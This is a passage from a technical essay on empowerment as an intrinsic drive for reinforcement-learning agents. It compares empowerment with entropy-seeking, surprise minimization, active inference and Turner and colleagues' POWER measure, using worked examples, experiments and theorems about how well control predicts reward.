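| Train the two policies in separate episodes | The robot no longer reliably reached the centre of the arena, nor the gripper the blocks |
| Apply the penalty throughout | Far fewer achievements in Crafter |
| Never apply the penalty | More than nine achievements in Crafter, but the estimate is no longer a lower bound |
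| Replace the map of directions with a more flexible classifier | When the outcome was the ball's position, the ball reached 280 cells of the arena instead of 539 |

The highest score in Crafter thus came from a version that had stopped estimating empowerment. Another comparison concerned the starting state, which the definition of empowerment holds fixed. In Crafter, a classifier trained to hold it fixed gave the best results. With the alternative, estimated empowerment collapsed, although the agent still unlocked many achievements. For the four-legged robot, the version that followed the definition failed. The classifier learned to recognize skills from tiny disturbances of a particular starting position, and the robot hardly moved.

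This failure follows from the Gaussian formula. In a simulator with almost no noise, a slight difference in one joint's angle is enough to identify a skill, so a motionless robot can have many bits of empowerment. Eysenbach and colleagues warned in 2018 that a slight difference between states makes skills distinguishable but not meaningfully diverse. The flexible classifier gave the four-legged robot a higher empowerment estimate than standard SEE did, although the robot covered less ground.

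SEE's main defence is to add random noise to the states the classifier receives during training, so that differences smaller than the noise no longer help it identify a skill. The researchers chose the amount of noise separately for each environment, using five times as much for the four-legged robot as for the gripper. They added none in Crafter, where the inventory changes by whole items.

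## Is empowerment the natural way to combine the two drives?

SEE begins training with a reward that isn't a valid estimate of empowerment, because its agents explore too little under the valid one. If empowerment fully combined variety and predictability, the agents shouldn't need a different reward at the start. Whether empowerment is still the natural way to combine the two drives depends on what the combination should achieve.

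A natural combination of the two drives should reduce to either one in worlds where the other makes no difference. It should also set how to weigh variety against unpredictability, for a better reason than the designer's taste. An agent that follows it should look for variety in a dull place and for order in a chaotic one. Schemes that alternate the drives, such as the two opposed policies in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, keep both intact but need an extra rule for when to switch between them.

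Empowerment contains a version of each drive. Without noise, it ranks situations by outcome entropy alone. If outcome entropy is the same everywhere, as when a robot chooses between floors that differ only in slipperiness, it ranks them by residual entropy alone. Neither version matches the original drive, because state-entropy maximization concerns the places an agent visits and surprise minimization concerns a tally of past states.

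An empowerment maximizer shows both kinds of behaviour, but both come from a single preference for control. With a long enough horizon, it leaves a quiet corridor for a wide floor, and it should avoid a room where its moves have random results. It stops looking for variety, though, once it has found the best position.

### Why a weight of one

Empowerment is the member of the family H(S′) − λH(S′|A) with λ = 1. The best argument that it is the natural way to combine the two drives is that this weight has properties that no other weight has.

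One is that the units of measurement don't matter, as in the example of the robot on the 2-metre track, though they do at other weights. Suppose a robot can turn the dial on either of two amplifiers. The quiet amplifier's dial has four positions, which divide the range from 1 to 5 watts into four bands. The loud one's has two positions, which divide the range from 100 to 108 watts into two bands. Each position produces a random power within its band, with every value equally likely. If the robot uses all positions equally often, it has 2 bits of control over the quiet amplifier and 1 bit over the loud one. The table gives the scores when the robot's meter shows watts and when it shows decibels, a logarithmic scale.

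| Weight λ | Quiet, in watts | Loud, in watts | Quiet, in decibels | Loud, in decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.66 | −1.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.34 | 3.58 |

When the weight λ is 0 or 2, the choice of amplifier depends on the meter's scale. Changing the scale adds the same amount to an amplifier's outcome entropy and to its residual entropy, so its score changes by (1 − λ) times that amount. Decibels compress high powers, so the amount differs between the two amplifiers and their ranking can flip. When λ is 1, the score doesn't change.

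Similarly, splitting outcomes that can be counted changes their entropy, though renaming them never does. If the robot's log also records whether an unrelated clock shows an odd or even second, both entropies rise by 1 bit and the score rises by 1 − λ.

A weight of one also means that an agent can't raise its score by tampering with what it has already sensed. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, applies it to an agent whose actions A affect the state of the world X, which in turn determines its observation O:

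I(A;O) ≤ I(A;X).

At a weight of 2, the robot with four reliable moves and a random screen scores −1, and it could raise this to 2 by covering the part of its camera that faces the screen. At a weight of zero, it could raise its score by wiring a random number generator into the camera. Neither change raises the score at a weight of one. The theorem doesn't help if the robot can write directly to its own sensor, a case that Csaky excludes. A robot that can paint pictures on its lens can control much of what it observes, even though it may have no control over the world.

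Finally, the number of bits has a practical meaning. Shannon proved that people can send messages through a noisy channel at any rate below its capacity, with as few errors as they like, and that no code can do this at a higher rate. On the slippery floor, someone who sees only where the robot lands could receive messages from it at nearly 0.96 bits per step, if the two had agreed on a code and each step began under the same conditions. The same floor's score of −0.08 at a weight of 2 has no such interpretation. However, Shannon's guarantee is for long messages, and a robot with only one step to take can't average out its errors.

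These are good reasons to use a weight of one in a measure of control, but they don't show that an agent should be indifferent to noise. Suppose two workshops have identical tools, but one is next to a building site, with unpredictable bangs that never hide the effect of a tool. Both workshops give the same empowerment, but most people would choose the quiet one, perhaps because ignoring noise takes effort, which the formula leaves out. The formula also leaves out any drive to visit new places, as the agents that settled in the middle of a grid showed.

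### Rivals of the same form

Several other objectives also set variety against unpredictability. Predictive information, which Nihat Ay and colleagues proposed as a drive for robots in 2008, conditions on the past instead of the action. For one step it is

I(S;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S).

Chen and Prokopenko point out that predictive information is zero both when the agent's experience has no variety and when it is completely random. They also explain that in predictive information, actions come from the policy the agent is following, whereas empowerment assumes the agent is free to act in any way.

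Predictive information combines the two drives more literally in one respect, because its first term is the entropy of the states the agent actually visits, which a state-entropy maximizer tries to raise. But it also counts regularity that the agent doesn't control. Suppose a conveyor belt carries one robot through eight rooms in a fixed order, while another robot moves freely among five connected rooms. The robot on the belt gets 3 bits of predictive information. The free robot gets at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, by visiting its rooms in a fixed cycle. The ranking reverses for empowerment, which is zero for the robot on the belt and 2.32 bits for the free robot.

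Active inference uses a quantity called expected free energy, which an agent tries to keep low. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, write it for a policy π as

G(π) = D(Q(s|π)‖P(s)) + E[H(P(o|s))].

Here Q(s|π) is the agent's forecast of the states the policy will lead to, and P(s) describes the states the agent prefers. The first term is risk again, now for states instead of observations. The second term, ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observation o once the state is known. Switching on a light in a dark room reduces ambiguity, because what the agent sees then depends more reliably on where things are.

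In an appendix, Friston and colleagues argue that active inference reduces to maximizing empowerment if every policy carries the same risk, because risk then makes no difference to the choice. They consider a free energy for the agent's whole repertoire of policies and rewrite it as

F = E[D(Q(s|π)‖P(s))] − I(Π;S),

where Π is the policy, treated as a random variable, S is the final state and the average runs over policies. If every policy has the same risk, the first term is constant, and an agent can lower F only by raising the mutual information.

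The condition about risk is more restrictive than it sounds. The same appendix shows that average risk itself contains mutual information. Applied to states, the split is

E[D(Q(s|π)‖P(s))] = D(Q(s)‖P(s)) + I(Π;S).

Substituting this into the formula for F makes the mutual information cancel, which leaves only D(Q(s)‖P(s)), the mismatch between preferred states and the states the agent expects overall.

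Suppose an agent likes the four rooms of a flat equally. If it can choose its room, each of its four policies has a risk of 2 bits. Using them equally often gives it 2 bits of mutual information, so F is zero. If a machine instead moves it to a random room whatever it does, risk and mutual information are both zero, so F is zero again. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment in the first case and none in the second. The claim by Friston and colleagues is therefore correct for the maximization inside the definition of empowerment, where an agent decides how often to use each of a set of equally risky policies, but it doesn't extend to choosing between situations that offer different amounts of control.

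Kiefer makes a related argument. Without preferences, minimizing expected free energy maximizes the mutual information between states and observations. Kiefer concludes that the agent in effect also maximizes the information between its actions and observations. This doesn't follow, since a train passenger can tell from the view where the train is without having any influence on where it goes.

According to *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), minimizing expected free energy is equivalent to seeking information only if the agent's inferences are exact and outcomes are deterministic. When outcomes are random, the agent also favours actions that make them less variable.

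The same cancellation occurs in the framework that Danijar Hafner and colleagues proposed in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*. An agent there has an actual joint distribution p of sensory inputs x and internal variables z, which can include actions and skills, and it tries to bring this close to a target distribution τ:

minimize D(p(x,z)‖τ(x,z)).

For actions and outcomes, the divergence splits into

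E[D(p(s′|a)‖τ(s′))] − E[log τ(a|s′) − log p(a)].

The second average is the reward that skill-learning methods get from a decoder. If the decoder is accurate, this average equals the mutual information. The first average then contains the same mutual information, and the total is D(p(s′)‖τ(s′)). Suppose the target is spread evenly over the rooms of the four-room flat. A robot that can choose among only three of them has a divergence of at least log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits. A robot that the machine moves at random among all four has a divergence of zero, so it does better on this objective even though it has no control. Empowerment is 1.58 bits for the first robot and zero for the second.

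These two objectives capture the original drives more fully than empowerment does. If the preferred distribution is uniform, the remaining divergence falls as outcome entropy rises, so the agent seeks entropy from any source. If the preference concentrates on a few states, the agent mainly avoids surprise. But the relative weight of the two drives then depends on preferences that someone has to supply.

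The maximum occupancy principle becomes a rival of the same form if its weight on transition entropy is negative. With weights of 1 and −1, its score for a single step is

H(A|s) − H(S′|s,a).

This score differs from the mutual information by H(A) − H(S′), so it is too high when many actions lead to few outcomes, as on the panel of dead buttons, and too low when there is noise unrelated to the action. The room with four reliable moves and a random screen scores −1, although its empowerment is 2 bits. Kiefer calls the negative weight a departure from the spirit of the principle, but derives a free energy for empowerment from a similar difference, the entropy of policies minus the entropy of observations given the policy. This difference equals the mutual information only if policies and observations have the same entropy.

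### Control and knowledge

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue that a drive for control would make an agent learn about a world it doesn't know. They start from the philosophical view that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. On this view, looking for causes resembles looking for actions with reliable effects. They conclude that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model.

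Csaky constructs small worlds in which knowledge and control come apart completely. In one, an agent sees a hidden n-bit variable at the start, but its actions have no effect on anything. It knows everything there is to know and has zero empowerment. In another, the agent never sees the hidden variable, but it can set m switches that have nothing to do with it. It has m bits of empowerment and learns nothing. A third agent erases the thing it has to predict. Its forecast that the thing will be blank is always right, although it never found out what was there. (Prediction in these examples means knowing a hidden or future fact, which isn't the same as having low residual entropy.)

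The claim by Yiu and colleagues therefore needs a narrower reading. They say that an intervention can be purely theoretical, and give the example of the moon and the tides. Someone who learns that the moon causes the tides has a better causal model but no new control, because nobody can move the moon. An agent can also have control without a model, because channel capacity depends on the world and not on the agent's beliefs, although the agent needs a model to use that control.

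Csaky also used exact calculations to compare objectives in tiny worlds with a 4-bit hidden variable. One world offered an irrelevant 8-bit display that the agent could set. The empowerment maximizer chose the display, learned nothing about the hidden variable and later succeeded 6.2% of the time, the rate for guessing among 16 possibilities. In another world, the agent had to move before it could make a useful observation. An agent that looked for information only one step ahead assigned no value to moving there, and it also succeeded 6.2% of the time. Csaky proves that if an agent can learn a fact only from certain positions, and wouldn't end up in one of them anyway, it needs some control over its position to learn the fact.

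Empowerment can give an agent a reason to seek knowledge that leads to control. Friston and colleagues describe a game with three arms. One outer arm wins and the other loses, but the player doesn't know which is which and can't switch after choosing one. The middle arm has no effect on winnings but indicates which outer arm wins. An active inference agent pulls the middle arm first because the cue reduces its uncertainty. An agent that calculates empowerment over its winnings from its own forecasts would do the same. Before the cue, it gives each outer arm an even chance of winning, so its calculated empowerment is zero. After a cue that is right 95% of the time, as in their simulations, it is 0.71 bits. If the cue concerned something neither agent could affect, only the active inference agent would have a reason to look.

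In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) tested whether this indirect incentive is enough. Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that maximizing empowerment gives an agent no reason to improve its model of the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani had speculated that it does give the agent a reason, because control requires an accurate model. Massari and colleagues trained one network to predict the next observation from the current one, and a second to make the same prediction when also given the action. The agent's extra reward was the amount by which knowing the action improved the prediction.

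The experiments compared this agent with a "curious" one, which got extra reward for observations that a network compressed poorly, and with one that had only the task reward. The tasks were small grid worlds that rewarded an agent only for reaching the final goal. The table gives the average number of steps, over ten runs, before an agent solved the task reliably. Runs that never succeeded count as 10 million steps.

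| World | Task reward only | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms joined by doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Corridor with a key behind a door | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

The empowerment-inspired agent was significantly faster than the agent without extra reward in the first and third worlds. It was slower than the curious agent in the first world and faster in the third. In the second world, no differences were significant across all runs, but when the researchers excluded one run in which two of the agents failed, the curious agent was significantly faster than the other two.

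These results suggest that a reward for controllable change can help an agent find a distant goal, but they are weaker evidence about empowerment itself. The reward reflects the actions the agent actually takes, not the best distribution over actions, and Massari and colleagues need three assumptions to connect it with empowerment. The layouts changed between episodes but nothing in them moved at random, so the experiments didn't test the main advantage empowerment should have over curiosity.

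*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (2021) combines the drives more directly by rewarding an agent for improving its estimate of empowerment. With the two unlabelled lamp buttons, such an agent would gain 1 bit from the first press and nothing from later ones, so it would move on. In simple grid worlds, this kind of reward still led agents to explore everywhere, but they concentrated on areas where they seemed to have more influence and avoided traps and very random areas. This is close to what a combination of the drives should produce. But the reward falls to zero once the estimates are accurate, and after that it gives the agent no reason to prefer a place with more control.

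### How people weigh variety and control

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for all three motives in people in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over play a simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes, without giving them a goal or showing a score. From the recordings, they calculated the entropy of the situations each player had been in, the information gained from new experiences, and empowerment. Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements. Information gain was not related to achievements, perhaps because a player can score high on it by trying actions that do nothing.

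Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the better guide early in exploration and control the better guide later. If so, the natural way to combine the two drives would be to use them in sequence instead of in a single formula.

The way they measured empowerment offers a simpler explanation. They estimated one-step empowerment for every situation from the player's own record and added up the results, treating anything the player hadn't tried as uncontrollable. This total grows with the number of situations a player has tried, whereas entropy grows only with the logarithm of that number. Suppose a player goes from 16 equally frequent situations to 32 and then 64, with the same control in each. Entropy rises from 4 bits to 5 and then 6, while total empowerment doubles each time. The two curves would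 differ in shape even if the player's motives never changed. The link with achievements also comes partly from the game's design, since it awards them for meaningful changes that a player can bring about.

Better evidence that people value control for its own sake comes from infants. Yiu and colleagues describe classic experiments in which a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to make the mobile move. In similar studies, babies kept producing an effect while barely looking at it. They smiled and cooed when the effect depended on their actions, but not when it happened by itself.

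For their own first study, Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had three slots. On one machine, every slot produced a star of the same size. On another, the size of the star matched the size of the slot. The third produced one of three sizes at random. In bits, with the slots used equally often, the machines compare as follows:

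| Machine | Outcome entropy | Residual entropy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size matches the slot | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Random size | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

Yiu and colleagues call the first machine "purely controllable", but its empowerment is zero because the choice of slot doesn't affect the outcome. Someone who wanted only variety would like the matching machine and the random one equally, while someone who wanted only predictability would like the matching machine and the constant one equally.

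When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the matching machine. The random machine was the least popular, and 20% of children chose it. When asked which they would keep to play with, both groups chose the random machine more often. Most adults (59%) still chose the matching machine, but the children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three.

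The popularity of the matching machine is consistent with any positive weight λ on residual entropy, including the weight of one that defines empowerment. The choice between the other two machines is more informative about the weight. The constant machine scores zero at any weight and the random machine scores 1.58 × (1 − λ), so they tie only at a weight of one. For work, both groups chose the constant machine more often than the random one, which suggests a weight above one. The shift towards the random machine for play suggests a lower weight.

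Other explanations are possible. The participants had just completed tasks for which the matching machine was most useful, and some children may have answered carelessly. Yiu and colleagues also suggest children may be especially sensitive to information gain. If the shift is real, people's tolerance for noise depends on what they are doing, and a fixed weight of one can't describe both settings.

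A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines that each varied the size and brightness of the stars. On one, the slot determined the size and the brightness was random, and the other did the reverse. Asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. For making things brighter, 71% and 88% chose the one that controlled brightness. The participants had noticed which differences they could control and ignored the random ones. However, both machines have an empowerment of 1.58 bits, so participants could only choose between them based on the goal.

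## Does subtracting noise give a better measure of power?

The people who picked a star machine for making things bigger or brighter already had a goal, but often the goal comes later. Salge and colleagues expect most people to say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. They call this advantage preparedness and offer empowerment as a way to measure it. A more direct way is to average how well an agent could do at many possible goals from its present position. If empowerment is a good measure of power in this sense, an agent with more bits of empowerment should do better at whatever goal it turns out to have.

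### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal here is a reward function R, which gives every state a reward. V*(s) is the largest discounted total of rewards that an agent can expect to collect from state s. Their measure, POWER, averages it over a distribution of reward functions:

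POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state has an independent reward, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can settle in either of two states, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. With k states to choose from, POWER is k/(k + 1).

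Empowerment in these noiseless cases is log₂ k, so it ranks the agents in the same order. However, an extra bit doesn't always add the same amount of reward. Going from 2 options to 4 raises POWER by 0.133, while going from 64 to 128 raises it by only 0.008, even though both add 1 bit.

### Objections to both measures

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. The same is true for a robot that has to return to a hallway after each visit to one of two rooms. If it starts in the hallway, its empowerment is 1 bit for any odd number of steps, because it can choose which room it ends up in, and zero for any even number, because it always ends up back in the hallway.

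Ji and colleagues' random stopping time answers this objection because the discount factor sets its timescale. The robot's empowerment becomes γ/(1 + γ) bits, which approaches half a bit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment can miss control along the way, because it measures only control over where the agent ends up. Suppose two restaurants each offer two starters and two desserts. One serves only two set menus, and the other lets diners combine any starter with any dessert. A diner has 1 bit of empowerment in both restaurants, whether we measure at the first course or the second. But if every dish has an independent reward between 0 and 1, the best meal is worth 1.33 on average with free choice and 1.23 with set menus. A random stopping time doesn't help, because it still selects a single course, which gives 1 bit of information about the diner's choices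 in either restaurant.

Turner and colleagues concede that an adjusted version of empowerment might handle such cases, perhaps by measuring whole trajectories. They still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes because it uses optimal value. Turner repeated this view in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Others have since made the adjustment. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) measure the whole sequence of states and let the agent react to what it sees. In a deterministic world, their version is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, so it gives 1 bit for the set menus and 2 bits for free choice. To avoid counting a reaction to chance as control, they use directed information, which sums the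 information that the actions so far provide about each new state, given the states before it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) also uses directed information, following Capdepuy.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects to POWER because someone must choose a distribution of rewards, and because it doesn't distinguish control from luck. If a state gives high reward whatever the agent does, its POWER is high even though the agent controls nothing. (This can't happen when all states have independent rewards from the same distribution, as in the examples here.) Oberman also objects to empowerment because it has no connection to reward, so a loss of bits doesn't measure how much worse off someone is by their own standards.

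Turner and colleagues accept that POWER depends on the distribution. If only being shut down earns a reward, the shutdown state has the most POWER. They therefore consider all the distributions that result from swapping rewards among states, and prove that one state has at least as much POWER as another for most of them if its options include a copy of the other's.

Both measures can exaggerate what a real agent could do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They imagine an agent with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. In one state, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, two special actions each lead to a different outcome, and the rest lead to a third. The second state has more POWER, and its empowerment is 1.58 bits instead of 1, yet an agent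 would almost certainly never find the special actions by trial and error.

Turner and colleagues respond with a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. Effective empowerment makes a similar correction. If the agent picks each action with equal probability, the mutual information is 1 bit on the left and nearly zero on the right.

### When every reasonable measure agrees

Some comparisons don't depend on which measure we choose. Oberman calls one position at least as powerful as another if the agent can bring about every future from the first that it could from the second. The agent can then do at least as well from the first position under any reward function, and any measure that respects this ordering scores the first at least as high as the second.

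On the slippery floor, for example, subtracting noise is clearly an improvement. A robot with four reliable moves can imitate the slippery ones by sometimes picking a direction at random, but a robot on the slippery floor can't imitate reliable moves. Slipping reduces empowerment from 2 bits to 0.96, and if the robot stays where it lands, it also reduces POWER from 0.80 to 0.72. But slipping doesn't change the number of cells the robot can reach, which is still four, or the highest outcome entropy, which is still 2 bits.

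### A lottery, two doors and three targets

The comparison is harder when neither agent can imitate the other. Consider three agents that each take one action and then stay wherever it leads:

- **Lottery.** The only action leads to one of eight outcomes, all equally likely.
- **Two doors.** Each door leads reliably to its own outcome.
- **Three targets.** The agent hits the target it aims at 85% of the time. A miss is equally likely to land on either of the others.

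Each outcome again has an independent reward between 0 and 1, and the agent knows the rewards before it acts. The average reward from its best action then equals POWER. Entropies and empowerment in the table are in bits, and outcome entropy is the highest the agent can achieve.

| Options | Reachable outcomes | Outcome entropy | Residual entropy | Empowerment | Average best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
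| Lottery | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Two doors | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Three targets | 3 | 1.585 | 0.760 | 0.825 | 0.694 |

Empowerment correctly ranks the doors above the lottery, while counting outcomes and outcome entropy both rank the lottery higher. The lottery player can't choose among the eight outcomes, so knowing their rewards doesn't help. The result doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. As long as the outcomes have independent rewards from the same distribution, the better of two is worth at least as much on average as a random one, however many outcomes the lottery has.

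Counting outcomes ranks the doors and the targets correctly this time, but empowerment does not. The best of three rewards averages 0.75 and the other two average 0.375, so the agent with targets can expect 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.375 = 0.694. That is more than it can expect from the doors, although the targets provide 0.175 bits less empowerment.

Empowerment gives a bit of noise the same weight as a bit of variety, even though the noise may do less harm than the variety does good. Adding a third reliable option to the doors would add 0.585 bits of variety and raise the average best reward by 0.083, or 0.142 per bit. The misses add 0.760 bits of residual entropy but reduce the reward by only 0.056, or 0.074 per bit. A bit of noise here does only about half as much harm as a bit of variety does good, because a miss still lands on an outcome with some value.

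Empowerment is wrong in this way at any hit rate between 78% and just under 90%. If the rate is a little lower than 78%, the doors really are better, and the count of outcomes is wrong.

### Would another weight work better?

One possible remedy is to give noise less weight, using the score H(S′) − λH(S′|A). This score ranks the targets above the doors when λ is below 0.77, and the doors above the lottery when λ is above 0.67, so λ = 0.7 gets both comparisons right.

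But if the lottery has 32 outcomes instead of eight, the weight must be above 0.80 to rank the doors higher, which is too high to get the targets comparison right. The minimum weight approaches 1 as the lottery grows, so 1 is the smallest weight that ranks the doors above every such lottery. This is another point in favour of empowerment, but no fixed weight gets all these comparisons right.

The correct order also depends on how the rewards are distributed. Suppose each outcome has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth 0. The doors then give an average best reward of 0.990 and the targets 0.977. Most outcomes are good, so a third option adds little, and the main danger is landing on a bad one by accident. With these rewards, empowerment puts the doors and targets in the correct order, but counting doesn't.

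To test how often empowerment goes wrong, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 noisy choices in 1,000 groups of 50. Each choice had eight actions and five outcomes, with random probabilities linking them. The researchers compared empowerment with a score based on how likely the agent would be to get each outcome if it tried. The average rank correlation within a group was 0.58, which means the two measures put about 79% of pairs of choices in the same order. A count of reachable outcomes couldn't have ranked these choices, because every action had some chance of producing every outcome.

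These results are encouraging for empowerment, but as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the test favoured it. Every outcome was a possible goal, so none of the agent's control was wasted.

### Empowerment as a radius

The theorem by Ji and colleagues that potential empowerment is a kind of radius helps explain why empowerment and reward can disagree. In a finite world, the distributions over final states that an agent can bring about from a state s₀ form a convex shape with flat sides and corners. If we call this shape P(s₀), the theorem is

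E_pot(s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of D(p‖q).

The proof splits an average divergence in the same way as the average risk in active inference, with skills in place of policies. If skill z produces the distribution p_z and the average over skills is p̄, then for any distribution q,

average of D(p_z‖q) = I(Z;S₊) + D(p̄‖q).

The last term vanishes when q is p̄, so the mutual information is the smallest average divergence between the skills and a common centre. Potential empowerment is the largest value this smallest average can take when we choose the skills and how often to use each. By a standard duality theorem, we get the same value if we choose the centre before the skills. Once the centre is fixed, the average is largest when every skill in use is as far from it as possible, and that largest divergence is the radius. The farthest distributions are always at corners of the shape,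 because divergence is convex.

The theorem also holds in continuous worlds, under a mild technical condition on the policies, although the radius can then be infinite.

Leaving out the starting state, the three agents above have different shapes. The lottery's is a point, with a radius of zero. The doors give a line segment whose ends are 1 bit from the middle. The targets give a triangle whose corners are 0.825 bits from its centre, closer than they would be if the aim were reliable.

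A shape that contains another has a radius at least as large, so empowerment is consistent with Oberman's ordering. When neither shape contains the other, the choice of distance measure matters. Expected reward changes in proportion to probability, but divergence doesn't. For the agent with targets, missing 1% of the time lowers empowerment by 0.09 bits, and missing 15% of the time lowers it by 0.76 bits, about eight times as much. The loss in reward is 15 times as much. Rare misses therefore have a large effect on empowerment relative to their effect on reward.

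### A guarantee for unknown rewards

Salge and colleagues had proposed the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" that a drive for empowerment produces behaviour useful for a range of goals. Ji and colleagues give a partial proof for worlds with finitely many states.

In this setting, an agent learns a set of skills from a starting state before it knows the rewards. It then finds out the reward for every state and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Its adaptation value, J, is that expected reward averaged over all the rewards it might have faced. The rewards are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so luck averages out and an agent with no choice has a J of zero. In the simplest version, each state's reward has a variance of N, the number of states, so that splitting every state into two equal halves doesn't change J.

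The theorem gives a lower bound:

J ≥ I(Z;S₊) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.80,

where the mutual information is in nats. The right-hand side is about 0.34 times the number of bits.

The first of the proof's two parts compares any one skill with the result of picking a skill at random. Both have an expected reward of zero on average, so an agent that can choose the better option gains, on average, half the absolute difference between their expected rewards. When rewards are normally distributed, this average gain is proportional to the straight-line distance between the two options' probability distributions, after some rescaling.

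The second part shows that skills can't carry much information unless these distances are large. Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most ln(1 + x), where x is the chi-squared divergence, a measure based on squared differences in probability. This logarithm is at most c times the square root of x. Averaging over outcomes shows that the mutual information is at most c times the typical distance. Combining the two parts gives the bound.

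So a set of skills with high mutual information will be of some use for rewards of this kind. But the theorem doesn't imply that a set with more mutual information will be more useful than one with less. Under these assumptions, J is at least 0.34 for the doors and at least 0.28 for the targets. The actual values are 0.80 for the doors and 1.14 for the targets, so the agent with the targets does better despite its lower bound.

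Ji and colleagues make the same point with two reliable outcomes and three unreliable ones, but their hit rate is 23/30, or about 77%. At that rate, the three unreliable outcomes are better only because the reward variance in their example grows with the number of outcomes. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the two reliable outcomes are narrowly better, with an expected reward of 0.6667 compared with 0.6625. At a hit rate of 85%, the three unreliable outcomes are better under either assumption about rewards.

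The bound also loosens as the number of options grows. J is 2.3 times the guaranteed minimum with two reliable outcomes and 3.9 times with eight.

### When neighbouring outcomes are worth almost the same

The guarantee doesn't carry over to continuous worlds with smooth rewards. For example, a robot arm might be able to place a pin at any of 1,024 points, all within a millimetre of the same spot. There is no noise, so the pin's position identifies the command, and the arm has 10 bits of control over one step. With the random stopping time and γ = 0.95, it has 9.5 bits. But if rewards change by at most 1 per metre, the best command yields at most 0.0019 more reward than the worst.

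Ji and colleagues prove the general version. If each of K skills leads to its own target within distance ε of the same point, the mutual information is γ log K, but the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. In a continuous space, any number of targets can fit in a ball of any size, so empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit of choosing between skills is close to zero.

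This failure comes from the variety term, which treats every distinguishable position as a separate outcome. Residual entropy did not contribute, because the arm's targets have none. A count of options also treats every position as separate, and so does POWER if each position has its own independent reward. POWER is then 1,024/1,025 for the arm, far above the 0.667 for the two doors. It gives a sensible answer only if the distribution of rewards reflects that neighbouring positions are usually worth about the same.

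To keep empowerment finite, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the agent's observations, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) suggests measuring outcomes at a chosen resolution. With squares 1 centimetre wide, for example, all the pin positions could count as a single outcome, and the arm would have no empowerment. But whoever sets the resolution is deciding which differences matter, and that depends on the task, since a millimetre is crucial when threading a needle but not when parking a car.

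### When rewards favour some outcomes

The bound also assumes that every state's reward is equally uncertain, apart from the rescaling. Suppose both doors always give a reward of 0.5, while the rewards for the three targets still vary between 0 and 1. An agent choosing between the two situations by empowerment would take the doors, because they offer 1 bit rather than 0.825. It would get a reward of 0.5, although it could have got 0.694 on average from the targets.

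Ji and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens when rewards are uneven or correlated. The bound shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance that the rewards have in any direction, meaning any weighted combination of states. If rewards don't vary at all in some direction, the guarantee disappears.

They also prove that J can be zero however many bits of control the agent has, even when the total variance of the rewards stays the same. When K skills each lead to a separate target, the differences between the skills never cover every direction in which rewards could vary, so all the variation can be put in a direction that the agent's choice doesn't affect. For example, an agent might be able to enter any of a million rooms, with rewards that change from day to day but are the same in every room on any given day. It would have about 20 bits of control over where it goes, but its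 choice of room wouldn't affect its reward.

Salge and colleagues had warned of a related problem. An agent that maximizes empowerment won't seek out the state someone wants it to reach unless that state is highly empowered. POWER can handle uneven rewards, but only if someone supplies the right reward distribution. Empowerment was attractive partly because it didn't require one.

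## Where bits of control and power come apart

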